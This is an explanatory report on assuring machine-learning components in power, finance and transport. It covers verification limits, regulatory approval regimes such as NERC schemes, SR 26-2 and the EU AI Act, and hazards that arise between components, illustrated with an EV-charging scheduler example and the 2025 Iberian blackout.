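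Early successes in formal verification involved limited problems. For example, the 2021 AMLAS guidance mentions DeepSafe, a method that found regions of inputs for which an aircraft control network would always advise a weak left turn. The methods have improved since then, but Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal verification still could not handle networks as large as those in many industrial applications. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report severe difficulties with large general-purpose models, such as those that process language and images. They suggest verifying smaller parts of the system and the interfaces between them. A compact network that schedules power stations is therefore a much better candidate for a full proof than a language model that advises a control room.

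Many proofs for larger networks cover only small changes to particular examples. In the stop-sign case, the verifier adds artificial fog to each test image and calculates how much the detector can tolerate. In an illustrative result, the detector meets its target up to a fog level of 0.5 on a scale the engineers define. If fog on the road never exceeds that level, the engineers have a reasonable argument that the detector is robust to it. But the proof applies only to the images they tested, and real fog may not look like the artificial kind.

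A proof also depends on the facts that go into it. If hot weather reduces the capacity of the town's line to 95 MW, the worst overload rises from 5.5 to 10.5 MW. The proof about the network's output remains correct, but the operator can no longer use it to show that the line is safe within the old margin. Zheng and colleagues point out that a verified property of a model is useful in practice only when it matches what the surrounding system requires.

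### What current practice lacks

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, reported in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. One reason is that training usually minimises the average error, so a model can do badly in rare conditions if it does well in common ones.

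A demand forecaster could easily have this problem. Suppose its error is 1% in ordinary weather and 30% in severe storms, which make up 1% of hours. Its average error is only about 1.3%. If storms become ten times as common, the average rises to 3.9%, even though the model hasn't changed. The National Academies recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors would do more harm. Storms would then have their own target, which the forecaster would probably miss.

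Components also need to estimate their own uncertainty accurately. Outputs given with 99% confidence should be correct 99% of the time, so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously when confidence is low. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down to get a better view of it.

A component can also score well on tests for the wrong reasons. Researchers found that a system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on whether there was snow in the background. Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing details that should not matter and checking whether the answer changes, but the National Academies want better methods for this.

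The most difficult gap in testing is conditions that nobody expected. A component ought to detect when it has left its operating domain, but the detector may be a learned model that makes mistakes. Engineers can test the detector on unusual cases they have thought of, but they can't establish before deployment that those cases are typical of the unexpected conditions it will encounter.

Most of the National Academies' examples involve robots and cameras. Grid and finance models are just as weak in rare conditions, but they often work with tables of numbers, so problems such as snow in the background may take a different form.

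### When the surroundings start to react

In its last stage, AMLAS requires the team to record its assumptions about the component's operating environment, including the hardware, sensors, supporting software and likely inputs. For example, if the stop-sign detector runs on a small computer that stores numbers less precisely, the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. If the team has assumed daylight, the car must measure the light and respond safely when it gets dark.

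*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on the period before deployment. The 2025 version of AMLAS covers monitoring more fully, partly because experience showed the need for it. Doctors using an AI system to help diagnose prostate cancer found a hazard that the original analysis had missed: the system could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. Paterson and colleagues still list how to design good monitoring as an open question.

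Testing a component on recorded data means assuming that its surroundings don't react to it. This assumption is easy to leave out of the log because no recorded data can contradict it. Last year's electricity prices stay the same whatever a scheduler decides today, and a photographed stop sign doesn't move. A *shadow deployment*, in which the component receives live inputs while another system stays in control, still relies on this assumption because nobody acts on the component's outputs.

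The company with 500,000 home car chargers could run into this problem. Suppose its scheduler correctly forecasts, from past data, that electricity will cost $40 per MWh at 2 am and $50 at 4 am. It therefore starts the chargers at 2 am. Suppose also that every extra 100 MW of demand adds $1 to the price:

| Chargers starting at 2 am | Extra demand | Actual price per MWh | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
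| None (shadow deployment) | 0 MW | $40.00 | $0.00 |
| 1,000 | 7 MW | $40.07 | $0.07 |
| 50,000 | 350 MW | $43.50 | $3.50 |
| 500,000 | 3,500 MW | $75.00 | $35.00 |

The forecast is perfect in the shadow deployment and very good in a trial with 1,000 homes. But above about 143,000 chargers, 2 am is no longer the cheaper time. Retraining on the new prices may only move the problem to another hour. If the retrained scheduler sends every charger to 4 am instead, the price at 4 am rises to $85.

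On real streets, the delays from navigation apps in Los Angeles and from Waymo's confirmation checks similarly grew with the number of users.

The company can look for this pattern as it connects more homes. Ordinary changes, such as new power stations or a cold winter, can make a forecast worse regardless of how many chargers are running. If the error roughly doubles each time the number of chargers doubles, the chargers are a likely cause. The company can check by moving half of them to another hour for a few nights and seeing whether the error at 2 am falls. But rival schedulers may be following the same price, so the error can grow even if the company adds no chargers.

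## What approval of a component covers in power, finance and transport

A component that has passed its own tests may still need somebody's approval. An existing approval can save the assurer work, because someone else has already examined part of the case. It can also mislead an assurer who credits it with checks that nobody made. Four questions help to establish what it covers:

- What did the reviewer approve: a model, a machine, a site or a company's procedures?
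- What evidence did they require?
- Did anyone have to consider the other systems that the component affects?
- What happens when the component changes?

Approval requirements differ widely between the three sectors. An airliner can't carry passengers without a certificate, but a US bank can start using a credit model once its own staff have checked it. Many of the tools in a grid control room need no outside approval.

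### Power: the rules bind the company

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them. The standards apply to the companies that own and run the grid, whatever technology those companies use. An operator that breaks a standard because it relied on a poor demand forecast is responsible for the violation, whether the forecast came from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

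Mondaq (2026) says it is unclear whether a violation caused by an AI-driven decision carries the same exposure to penalties as one caused by a person, but adds that even unintentional violations carry a substantial risk of penalties. Operators therefore have good reason to check a forecaster carefully, although the reliability standards don't set a test it must pass.

Most of the guidance written specifically for AI is voluntary. NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024, but it creates no duties. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has issued principles for using AI in industrial equipment, and *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) summarises them for plant owners. The research institute EPRI (2026) is preparing evidence templates for utilities.

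State regulators, who oversee local utilities, have done even less. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry. It asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October.

NERC's cybersecurity standards apply more directly to software. A computer with access to critical grid equipment must meet requirements for access control, vulnerability checks and change management. One standard, CIP-010, requires companies to keep a baseline record of how their systems are configured and control any changes from that baseline.

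That works well for software that stays the same. But the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the baseline. For example, if a control room buys forecasts from a model on the supplier's own servers, the supplier could replace that model overnight while the control room's program and settings stayed the same. Ampyx Cyber has an interest in such problems because it sells advice on them, but the gap is easy to see from what the baseline records.

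### A grid scheme that needs approval in advance

NERC requires advance approval for one kind of automatic control, the *remedial action scheme*. These schemes detect a specific problem on the grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a power station when a line fails. FERC's order *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), which approved the current rules, gives their purpose as preventing "unintentional or unacceptable reliability risks" from the schemes themselves.

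Under NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the owner of a new scheme sends information about it to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid. This includes the scheme's location, the conditions that should trigger it, the action it takes and any technical studies showing that the action works. The coordinator has four months to respond, unless the two agree on another schedule. The owner must resolve every reliability issue the coordinator raises before putting the scheme into service.

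The review matters here because it covers more than the scheme itself. In a hypothetical example, losing one power line overloads a neighbouring one. One company's scheme responds by disconnecting a 300 MW wind farm, and another company's scheme disconnects a 300 MW gas plant. Either action alone would clear the overload, so each scheme would pass a test in which the other was absent. If both schemes act, the grid loses 600 MW, more than the 500 MW it has in reserve.

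Neither owner is well placed to notice this. An earlier draft, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2015), explains that the coordinator should do the review because it has the widest view of the grid and knows about problems in neighbouring areas. The coordinator is also less likely to have a business relationship with the owner that could influence the result.

After approval, a planning coordinator must evaluate at least every five years whether each scheme still works as intended and avoids harmful interactions with other schemes and control systems. For most schemes, it must also establish that the grid would remain stable, without cascading failures, if any single part malfunctioned and triggered the scheme by mistake. Owners must test each scheme at least every six years. If a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, they have 120 days to analyse what happened.

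An assurer could apply almost all of this to a learned scheme, but would have to interpret some terms, including "malfunction". A broken relay is plainly a malfunction, but the term may not cover a neural network that runs perfectly and gives the wrong answer to an unusual input, even though the effect on the grid would be the same. A cautious reviewer would treat the wrong answer as a malfunction and ask how the grid would respond.

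Updates are harder because the owner needs a new review after changing the scheme's logic, unless the change only corrects existing errors. Retraining a model changes its logic in nearly every sense that matters to the grid, though an owner might argue that it merely corrects errors. If an owner retrains every month and the coordinator takes the full four months to review a version, the owner will have trained four more by the time comments arrive. In practice, the owner can freeze the model between reviews or agree on a faster process, and freezing it is much simpler to assure.

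These rules don't cover most of the AI now used in control rooms. ERCOT's battery forecasts, for example, are not remedial action schemes, because people decide what to do with them.

### Approving the connection instead of the software

Grid rules can also regulate what passes through a connection without examining the software behind it. Regulators are now extending this approach to data centres, many of which train and run AI models.

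In a March 2026 filing, NERC's president cited events in Virginia and Texas in which data centres had "responded to, and amplified, grid instability", according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). For instance, a data centre may switch to its own backup power to protect its servers when the voltage dips. If several do so at once, a large amount of demand disappears within seconds.

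On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory reliability standards for data centres by the end of the year. According to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026), FERC noted that computational loads, meaning large concentrations of servers and related equipment, had caused or contributed to several grid disturbances. FERC also told NERC to register the companies responsible for these loads, which would make them directly accountable under the reliability rules. Until then, the rules had mostly treated data centres as ordinary customers.

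The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards can't take effect without FERC's approval. In the meantime, NERC has a non-binding guideline, which Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes as a bridge to the mandatory rules. FERC expects a plan for a second set of standards by March 2027.

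These rules are for buildings full of equipment and would apply equally to a cryptocurrency mine, but an assurer can still learn from them. A limit on how fast a site's demand may change applies whether a person, a timer or a learned scheduler causes the change. The grid operator can check compliance with a meter, even though nobody can inspect the scheduler's reasoning. The limit needs to account for all the sites together, because slow changes at 20 sites can add up to a large one.

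Market rules also cover interactions between bidding models, but only after the fact. FERC prohibits manipulation of electricity markets, and Mondaq warns that power companies using similar AI models to set their bids could face allegations of collusion even if the coordination was unintentional. The threat of an investigation gives companies a reason to keep records and supervise the software, but nobody has to run the models together before they go into use.

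### Finance: a model and its use

On 17 April 2026, the three main US banking regulators replaced the guidance on models that banks had followed since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The SR 26-2 guidance sets no enforceable standard, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. This flexibility makes sense because a model used to price a few specialised loans needs less scrutiny than one used to set reserves for a whole mortgage book. But it also means that an assurer can't treat a bank's claim to follow SR 26-2 as proof that the bank carried out any particular check.

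A bank reviews a model for a particular use. The factors in the guidance are how complex the model is, how much business depends on it and what that business is for. Even an accurate model can be risky if someone uses it for the wrong job. For example, a model built to rank credit-card applicants may order them correctly but be badly wrong about how many will default. The bank could then use it to choose customers, but it would be a poor basis for setting aside reserves.

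Reviewers examine the model's design, including its assumptions and data, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it as products, customers and markets change. They should be independent and senior enough to get the model changed. These checks normally begin before the model is first used, but a bank with an urgent need may start using it earlier if it adds suitable controls, such as a limit on how much it uses the model.

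Banks often buy models from suppliers who won't reveal the code or the training data. Under the guidance, the same principles apply to these models, and the bank should try to understand their design and performance and keep checking their results. The bank can check results without the supplier's help, but it will find it much harder to judge the design without seeing the code or training data.

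SR 26-2 does address interaction between models, under the heading of aggregate risk. Banks should consider how their models depend on each other and whether several rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. Suppose a bank uses one house-price forecast in its three models for approving mortgages, valuing the homes as security and calculating reserves. If the forecast is 10% too high, the bank lends too much, overvalues its security and holds too little against losses. Reviewers who assess each model separately could miss the error if they all take the forecast as given.

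This part of the guidance covers each bank separately. It doesn't include checking whether a bank's competitors bought the same forecast, which the supplier might refuse to disclose. Ten banks could each follow the guidance and still make the same mistake at the same time.

The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind it. Banks should still manage these tools using their general risk controls. A language-model agent might gather an applicant's documents, pass figures to a conventional credit model and then apply a fixed cut-off to the score. Only the credit model falls within the guidance, although an error in the figures it receives could do more damage than any flaw in the model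 itself.

### Who watches the whole financial system

The Bank of England issued its model-risk principles in 2023. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that they apply to every modelling technology but include factors relevant to AI, and that the Bank intended to build on them in 2026. She was replying to a committee of MPs that had accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. The principles are supervisory expectations, so they carry more weight than the American text. Supervisors have discussed topics such as independent validation, explainability and monitoring with the largest firms.

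The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, monitors AI in lending and insurance decisions, AI in markets, firms' reliance on AI suppliers, and cyber threats. In April 2026 it had seen no sign that firms were using advanced AI in a way that threatened the system, but it expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. It asked for more work on agents in payments and markets, and the Bank is working with other countries' authorities to develop simulations of trading agents.

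In Britain, a committee is responsible for what happens when many firms use similar models. This is an advantage over a regime that only supervises each bank separately. But it monitors components that firms have already approved for themselves, and a bank doesn't need the committee's permission to adopt the same model as everyone else.

Suppliers are a partial exception. Since late 2024, UK authorities have had rules for *critical third parties*, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Treasury can bring an AI or cloud company under direct oversight by designating it. The MPs wanted the Treasury to designate the major ones by the end of 2026, but when Breeden wrote in April, the Treasury had designated none and was still collecting evidence. Designation would address the risk that a shared supplier fails, but it would do less about the risk that a shared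 model keeps running and gives every bank the same bad answer.

European trading rules are more specific about testing. Since 2018, an EU regulation usually called RTS 6 has required investment firms to test a trading algorithm before deploying it or substantially updating it. The firm has to show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. It must test in an environment separate from the live market and then introduce the algorithm cautiously, with limits such as a cap on the number of orders. The rules apply to both simple formulas and learned models.

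Firms also have to review their systems every year, including tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A firm whose busiest minute had 10,000 messages would test with 20,000. These tests give useful evidence that the firm's computers can handle the load, but little evidence about prices, because the extra messages don't come from rivals who are watching the same market and adjusting their decisions.

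A separate check confirms that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems, and exchanges must have members certify that they have tested their algorithms against disorderly trading. Firms therefore have an explicit duty to consider the wider market, but each has to meet it without access to anyone else's algorithm.

### Aircraft, cars and trains

Aviation has the most developed way of dealing with interactions between systems. European rules for large aeroplanes require engineers to consider each system both separately and in relation to other systems, and American rules are similar. Engineers begin with failures of the whole aircraft, such as losing control during landing, and work out which combinations of faults could cause them. They then set requirements for each system according to how serious its failure would be. They set requirements for a learned component in the same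 way, so a reviewer can trace each requirement back to a hazard to the aircraft.

The process depends on the quality of the analysis, and the Boeing 737 MAX passed it with faulty requirements. The assessment also centres on one aircraft. Air traffic control manages the combined behaviour of many aircraft under its own safety rules.

Detailed methods for assuring learned components are still new. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and followed it with a formal proposal in November 2025. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard for developing aviation products that contain machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. Both efforts add ways to produce evidence about the learned component, while the existing assessment still covers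 how that component affects the aircraft.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own road vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the driving software before sale. Many other countries use UN regulations, under which an authority approves each type of vehicle. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, requires both an audit of the manufacturer's safety work and tests on tracks and public roads. In January 2026, a UN working group backed a draft regulation for automated driving more generally, centred on a safety case.

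Another UN rule, Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates and to work out whether each update affects something an authority has approved. If it does, they must go back to the authority. This process gives the assurer a record of which software each approval refers to, which would be valuable for a fleet like Waymo's that receives regular updates.

Voluntary standards fill in some of the detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI inside road vehicles. UL 4600, whose main author was Philip Koopman, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should include, and also covers the people and infrastructure the product interacts with. A developer who followed UL 4600 closely would have had to think about remote assistance, though not necessarily about a surge in requests like the one during the San Francisco blackout.

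Type approval assesses a vehicle among other traffic. It does not normally cover how many identical vehicles will share a hotline, because that number can change without any change to the vehicle. San Francisco has asked that operators revise their emergency plans whenever a fleet grows, which would trigger a review that type approval does not.

Other sectors could copy rail's approach. Under EU Regulation 402/2013, a company that makes a significant change to the railway must assess the risks and have an independent body check the assessment. Where the changed system connects to another company's, the companies must identify and manage the shared hazards together. For example, a train builder that adds a learned obstacle detector that can apply the brakes may have to work with the company that runs the signals, which needs to know how suddenly a train might stop. This cooperation is easier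 on a railway than in a financial market, because there are few companies and they know whose systems connect to theirs.

### Rules that cross sectors

The EU's AI Act covers some components in all three sectors. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and show that their systems are accurate and robust. They generally assess infrastructure components themselves. An amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

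The Act's introduction describes safety components narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example. An alarm that uses machine learning to detect dangerous faults in a substation would probably qualify. A forecasting model that helps decide which power stations run probably would not, although a bad enough forecast could cause more trouble than a missed alarm. The Act separately lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Cars, trains and aircraft mostly stay under their own safety laws.

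The Act does require documentation to describe how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. Providers must make the system resilient to errors that arise from such interaction, and their monitoring after release should analyse interaction with other AI systems where relevant. These duties could help an assurer, who could ask for the results. But the provider decides what is relevant, and it may know very little about what else is running in a customer's control room.

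The provider must assess the system again after a substantial modification. If a model continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. For example, a provider could set out how it will retrain a fault detector and how well each new version must perform. This suits learned components much better than a four-month review after every change, as long as the plan also limits how new versions may affect their surroundings.

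In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a voluntary profile for AI in critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note of 7 April 2026, announced the work and invited contributions. It sets no requirements. The profile is meant to help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need, such as predictable behaviour and a safe response to failure.

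The note covers effects on neighbouring systems in one example, software that keeps data centres running in an emergency without overloading the local utility. It also calls for common definitions across sectors, which would help a grid engineer and a data-centre operator describe the same hazard. It doesn't propose testing several components together or name anyone who should do it.

| Regime and status | What it covers | Evidence | Interaction with other systems | What a change triggers |
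|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC remedial action schemes (mandatory) | One automatic scheme | Design information and technical studies | Yes, with other schemes and grid controls | New review if the logic changes |
| NERC computational loads (proposed) | A site of 50 MW or more | Depends on the final rules | Yes, where the site meets the grid | Depends on the final rules |
| US guidance SR 26-2 (not enforceable) | A model in a particular use | Design review, results, monitoring | Only between one bank's models | The bank decides |
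| UK model-risk principles (supervisory expectations) | A bank's models | Independent validation and monitoring | A central committee monitors the system | The bank applies its own policy |
| EU trading rules (mandatory) | A firm's trading algorithms | Separate tests, stress tests, yearly review | Firms must avoid contributing to disorder | New tests before a substantial update |
| Aircraft certification (mandatory) | An aircraft and its systems | System safety assessment and development records | Yes, inside the aircraft | Major changes generally need approval |
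| UN vehicle rules (mandatory where adopted) | A type of vehicle | Audit, track tests and road tests | Traffic around one vehicle | New approval if the update affects it |
| EU rail rules (mandatory) | A significant change to the railway | Risk assessment and independent check | Yes, neighbours manage shared hazards | New assessment if the change is significant |
| EU AI Act (duties start in December 2027) | An AI system for a stated purpose | Mostly the provider's own assessment | Partly, in documents and monitoring | New assessment after a substantial modification |

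### Who would approve the home chargers?

The scheduler used by the company with 500,000 home chargers could fall outside all of these rules. It can move up to 3.5 GW of demand, 70 times the proposed threshold for a computational load, but the chargers aren't computers in a data centre, and each one draws 7 kW from a local cable. The scheduler responds to prices and doesn't protect the grid from faults, so it isn't a remedial action scheme. It also isn't a bank's model, and in Europe it probably wouldn't count as a safety component.

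The charger has passed electrical safety tests, the local utility may have agreed to each connection, and the company's computers may meet a security standard. Even if all these approvals of individual parts are sound, none of them shows what happens when half a million chargers start at 2 am.

The company could also grow from 1,000 homes to 500,000 without changing a line of code. Under a regime that requires review only after an update, the scheduler would never be reviewed again. SR 26-2 handles this better than most, since banks are expected to watch for conditions in which a minor model becomes important. NERC's five-yearly evaluation would also detect changes in the grid around a scheme, though a charging company can grow a great deal in five years.

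Regulators could close the gap with any of three measures already used elsewhere. They could limit how quickly the company's total demand may rise, let the grid operator review large schedulers, or require companies that follow the same price to look for shared hazards together. The limit would be the easiest to enforce because the operator could measure the rise in demand. Reviews would catch more problems, but the operator would need information about every large scheduler, including details that rival companies would rather keep secret. The joint search for hazards would be the hardest to organise because the companies may not know who else is following the price.

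For now, the charging company has to find these hazards itself. It can begin by listing its approvals and noting which dependencies on its map each reviewer examined. The list would show that no reviewer examined the connection between its chargers and its rivals'.

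## Finding the hazards that arise between components

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm if other things also go badly. For example, demand may rise faster than the grid's reserves can respond. A hazard can arise between components even when each one does its own job well.

*Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) makes this point about AI agents, but its argument is general and without data. The best-documented cases in power and finance involve ordinary relays, backup power supplies and trading programs, and investigators have not blamed an AI controller for any of the failures described below. The cases are still useful because disconnecting a solar farm at a given moment has the same effect on its neighbours whether a relay or a neural network does it.

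The table lists five mechanisms to look for. The assurer can go through the dependency map, stop at each shared signal, resource and supplier, and put the questions to the people who run the components on either side.

| Mechanism | Cause | Early sign | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised response | Many components react in the same way to one signal | Sudden steps in demand or orders, often at round times | What happens if they all act in the same minute? |
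| Protection settings that trip together | One unit's disconnection worsens conditions for the next | Small faults disconnect more and more equipment | If this unit disconnects, which others move closer to disconnecting? |
| Feedback between optimisers | Each component's output changes another's input | Regular swings that grow or take longer to fade | Does a small error shrink or grow as it goes round? |
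| Use of shared margin | Several components count on the same reserve | The reserve shrinks while every component's record stays good | Who else is counting on this reserve? |
| Common-cause failure | Several components contain the same fault | Their worst errors fall on the same days | What single mistake would make all of them wrong? |

### Half a million chargers start together

One home charger draws 7 kW, about as much as two or three kettles, and makes no visible difference to the grid. Suppose the price falls at 2 am and the charging company's scheduler starts all its chargers at once:

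```
500,000 x 7 kW = 3,500,000 kW = 3,500 MW
```

Grid operators keep fast reserves, which respond within seconds when generation and demand stop matching. In continental Europe, operators have traditionally sized these reserves for a sudden imbalance of 3,000 MW in either direction, according to the Italian energy regulator ARERA. A jump in demand upsets the balance just as the loss of a power station does, so the chargers would exceed the imbalance the reserves are sized for by 500 MW. About 429,000 chargers would be enough to reach 3,000 MW.

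The 3,000 MW figure needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the current requirement may now be higher. ENTSO-E's *35rd SO ESC Minutes* record ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, explaining that the rule covers the loss of two nuclear units and that a newer method based on probabilities should increase the reserve. ENTSO-E's *SAFA Policy on Load Frequency Control and Reserves* shows that in December 2025 operators amended the article on sizing these reserves.

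Exceeding it would not necessarily cause a blackout. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of demand suddenly left the grid in Virginia. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reported that the frequency rose from its normal 60 Hz to 60.092 Hz and that the grid operator PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes. That was a different grid and the imbalance was in the opposite direction, but the event shows that a large grid can survive a step of this size in good conditions. The danger is that the chargers could use up the fast reserves just before a power station fails.

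Engineers call this a *synchronised response*, in which many components act the same way at the same time because they share a signal, a rule or a model. In finance, it is usually called herding. Even when every charger works perfectly, they can all stop together when the price jumps, or restart together when the company's cloud host comes back after an outage. An assurer should therefore look for anything that could give them all the same instruction.

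The company should look for sudden changes in demand in data recorded every few seconds, because hourly data would barely distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. If the chargers all start at 2:00, they add an average of 3,500 MW over the next hour. If they start evenly over ten minutes, which the grid can cope with much more easily, the average is still about 3,200 MW.

Spreading the starts over a full hour would reduce the increase to about 58 MW a minute. The company can do this alone, but if two rivals of the same size follow the same price and spread their starts over the same hour, the combined increase is 175 MW a minute. A test of any one scheduler would reveal only a third of that increase.

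### How one disconnection leads to another

Just after 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

*Reactive power*, measured in Mvar, is the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying more of it raises the local voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage, so power plants can help by absorbing it when the voltage is high.

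Plants also have relays that disconnect them if the voltage gets high enough to damage equipment. A plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage at neighbouring plants rises towards the level at which their relays disconnect them too.

In an invented example, the voltage on a 400 kV network has risen to 430 kV. Three plants are each absorbing 100 Mvar, and losing any one of them adds 2 kV. The rules require plants to stay connected up to 435 kV, but somebody has set plant A to disconnect at 432 kV and plant B at 434 kV. Only plant C complies. A small disturbance then adds 2 kV:

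- At 432 kV, plant A disconnects, and the voltage rises to 434 kV.
- At 434 kV, plant B disconnects, and the voltage rises to 436 kV.
- At 436 kV, plant C disconnects, as the rules allow.

With correct settings, the voltage would have stopped at 432 kV and all three plants would have kept running. But if the rules also let the operator run the network at 435 kV, the same small disturbance could disconnect three compliant plants at once.

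### The Iberian blackout

Spain had both problems. The trouble began half an hour earlier, when power started to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France cut exports and reconnected lines. This calmed the swings but raised the voltage, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains. The collapse then took less than 90 seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbs |
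| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

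The reduction in output mattered because of how the renewable plants handled reactive power. They ran at a *fixed power factor*, which means they absorbed it in proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the arithmetic for a power factor of 0.98:

```
reactive power absorbed = 0.203 x output
0.203 x 500 MW = about 100 Mvar
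```

So when the plants cut their output by 500 MW, they also stopped absorbing about 100 Mvar, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. The equipment near Granada had been absorbing another 165 Mvar when it disconnected.

Operators could also absorb reactive power with shunt reactors, but they had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to decide on each switch and carry it out by hand, which was far too slow for the last 38 seconds.

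Both countries' emergency plans worked as designed, automatically disconnecting customers when the frequency fell. That is the right response to a shortage of generation. But here high voltage was causing the loss of generation, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

The main grid's voltage was also a poor guide to how close the relays were to acting. Just before the first big disconnection, it was 417.9 kV near Granada, below the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. Relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on the smaller network that connects it, which can differ from the main grid's. Albustami and Taha therefore designed a method that calculates the voltage at each relay and predicts which relays would act after a given event. In simulations, including one of a large network that reproduced the mechanism of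 the blackout, the method flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the relays' response time. Nobody has yet shown that it works in a control room, where relay settings may be missing or wrong.

### Broken rules and inadequate ones

The Iberian investigation is especially useful to an assurer because it found both units that broke the rules and units that followed inadequate rules. Checks on single components could have caught most of the violations, but they would have passed the compliant units.

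| Finding | Did it break a rule? | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Some plants disconnected below the required voltage | Yes | Compare each relay's setting with the rule |
| Some conventional plants missed their reactive power targets too often | Yes, unless they had an exemption | Compare recorded output with the targets |
| Renewable plants used a fixed power factor | No | Simulate many plants reducing output together |
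| The grid could reach 435 kV, while some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV | No | Compare the grid's limit with the plants' limits |
| Operators switched reactors by hand | No | Compare the switching time with the fastest likely rise in voltage |
| Emergency plans responded to frequency | No | Simulate a collapse that starts with high voltage |

The conventional plants had to match their reactive power targets at least 75% of the time. Some didn't, and plants faced no financial penalty for missing the target. The rules also set no deadline for responding to a change in voltage, so a plant could meet the 75% requirement and still be of little help in a sudden voltage rise.

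The voltage limits were a simpler mistake. Plants had to stay connected up to either 440 or 435 kV, depending on when they entered service. The Spanish grid could occasionally run at 435 kV, so the margin was 5 kV for some plants and zero for others. Anyone comparing the two rules could have seen this without a simulation.

The renewable plants could also operate in a mode that adjusts reactive power to the voltage. EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had required plants to have this capability for years but hadn't used it. The system operator was due to start using it in the last quarter of 2025. A certificate showing that a plant could control voltage would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have shown whether the function was on.

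It is harder to say how much damage the violations did. The trade publication Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the rules. But WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) points out that owners of some plants that disconnected before the blackout had no recordings of the fault, so the panel could not establish why those plants tripped. Those disconnections can't be classed as either violations or compliant.

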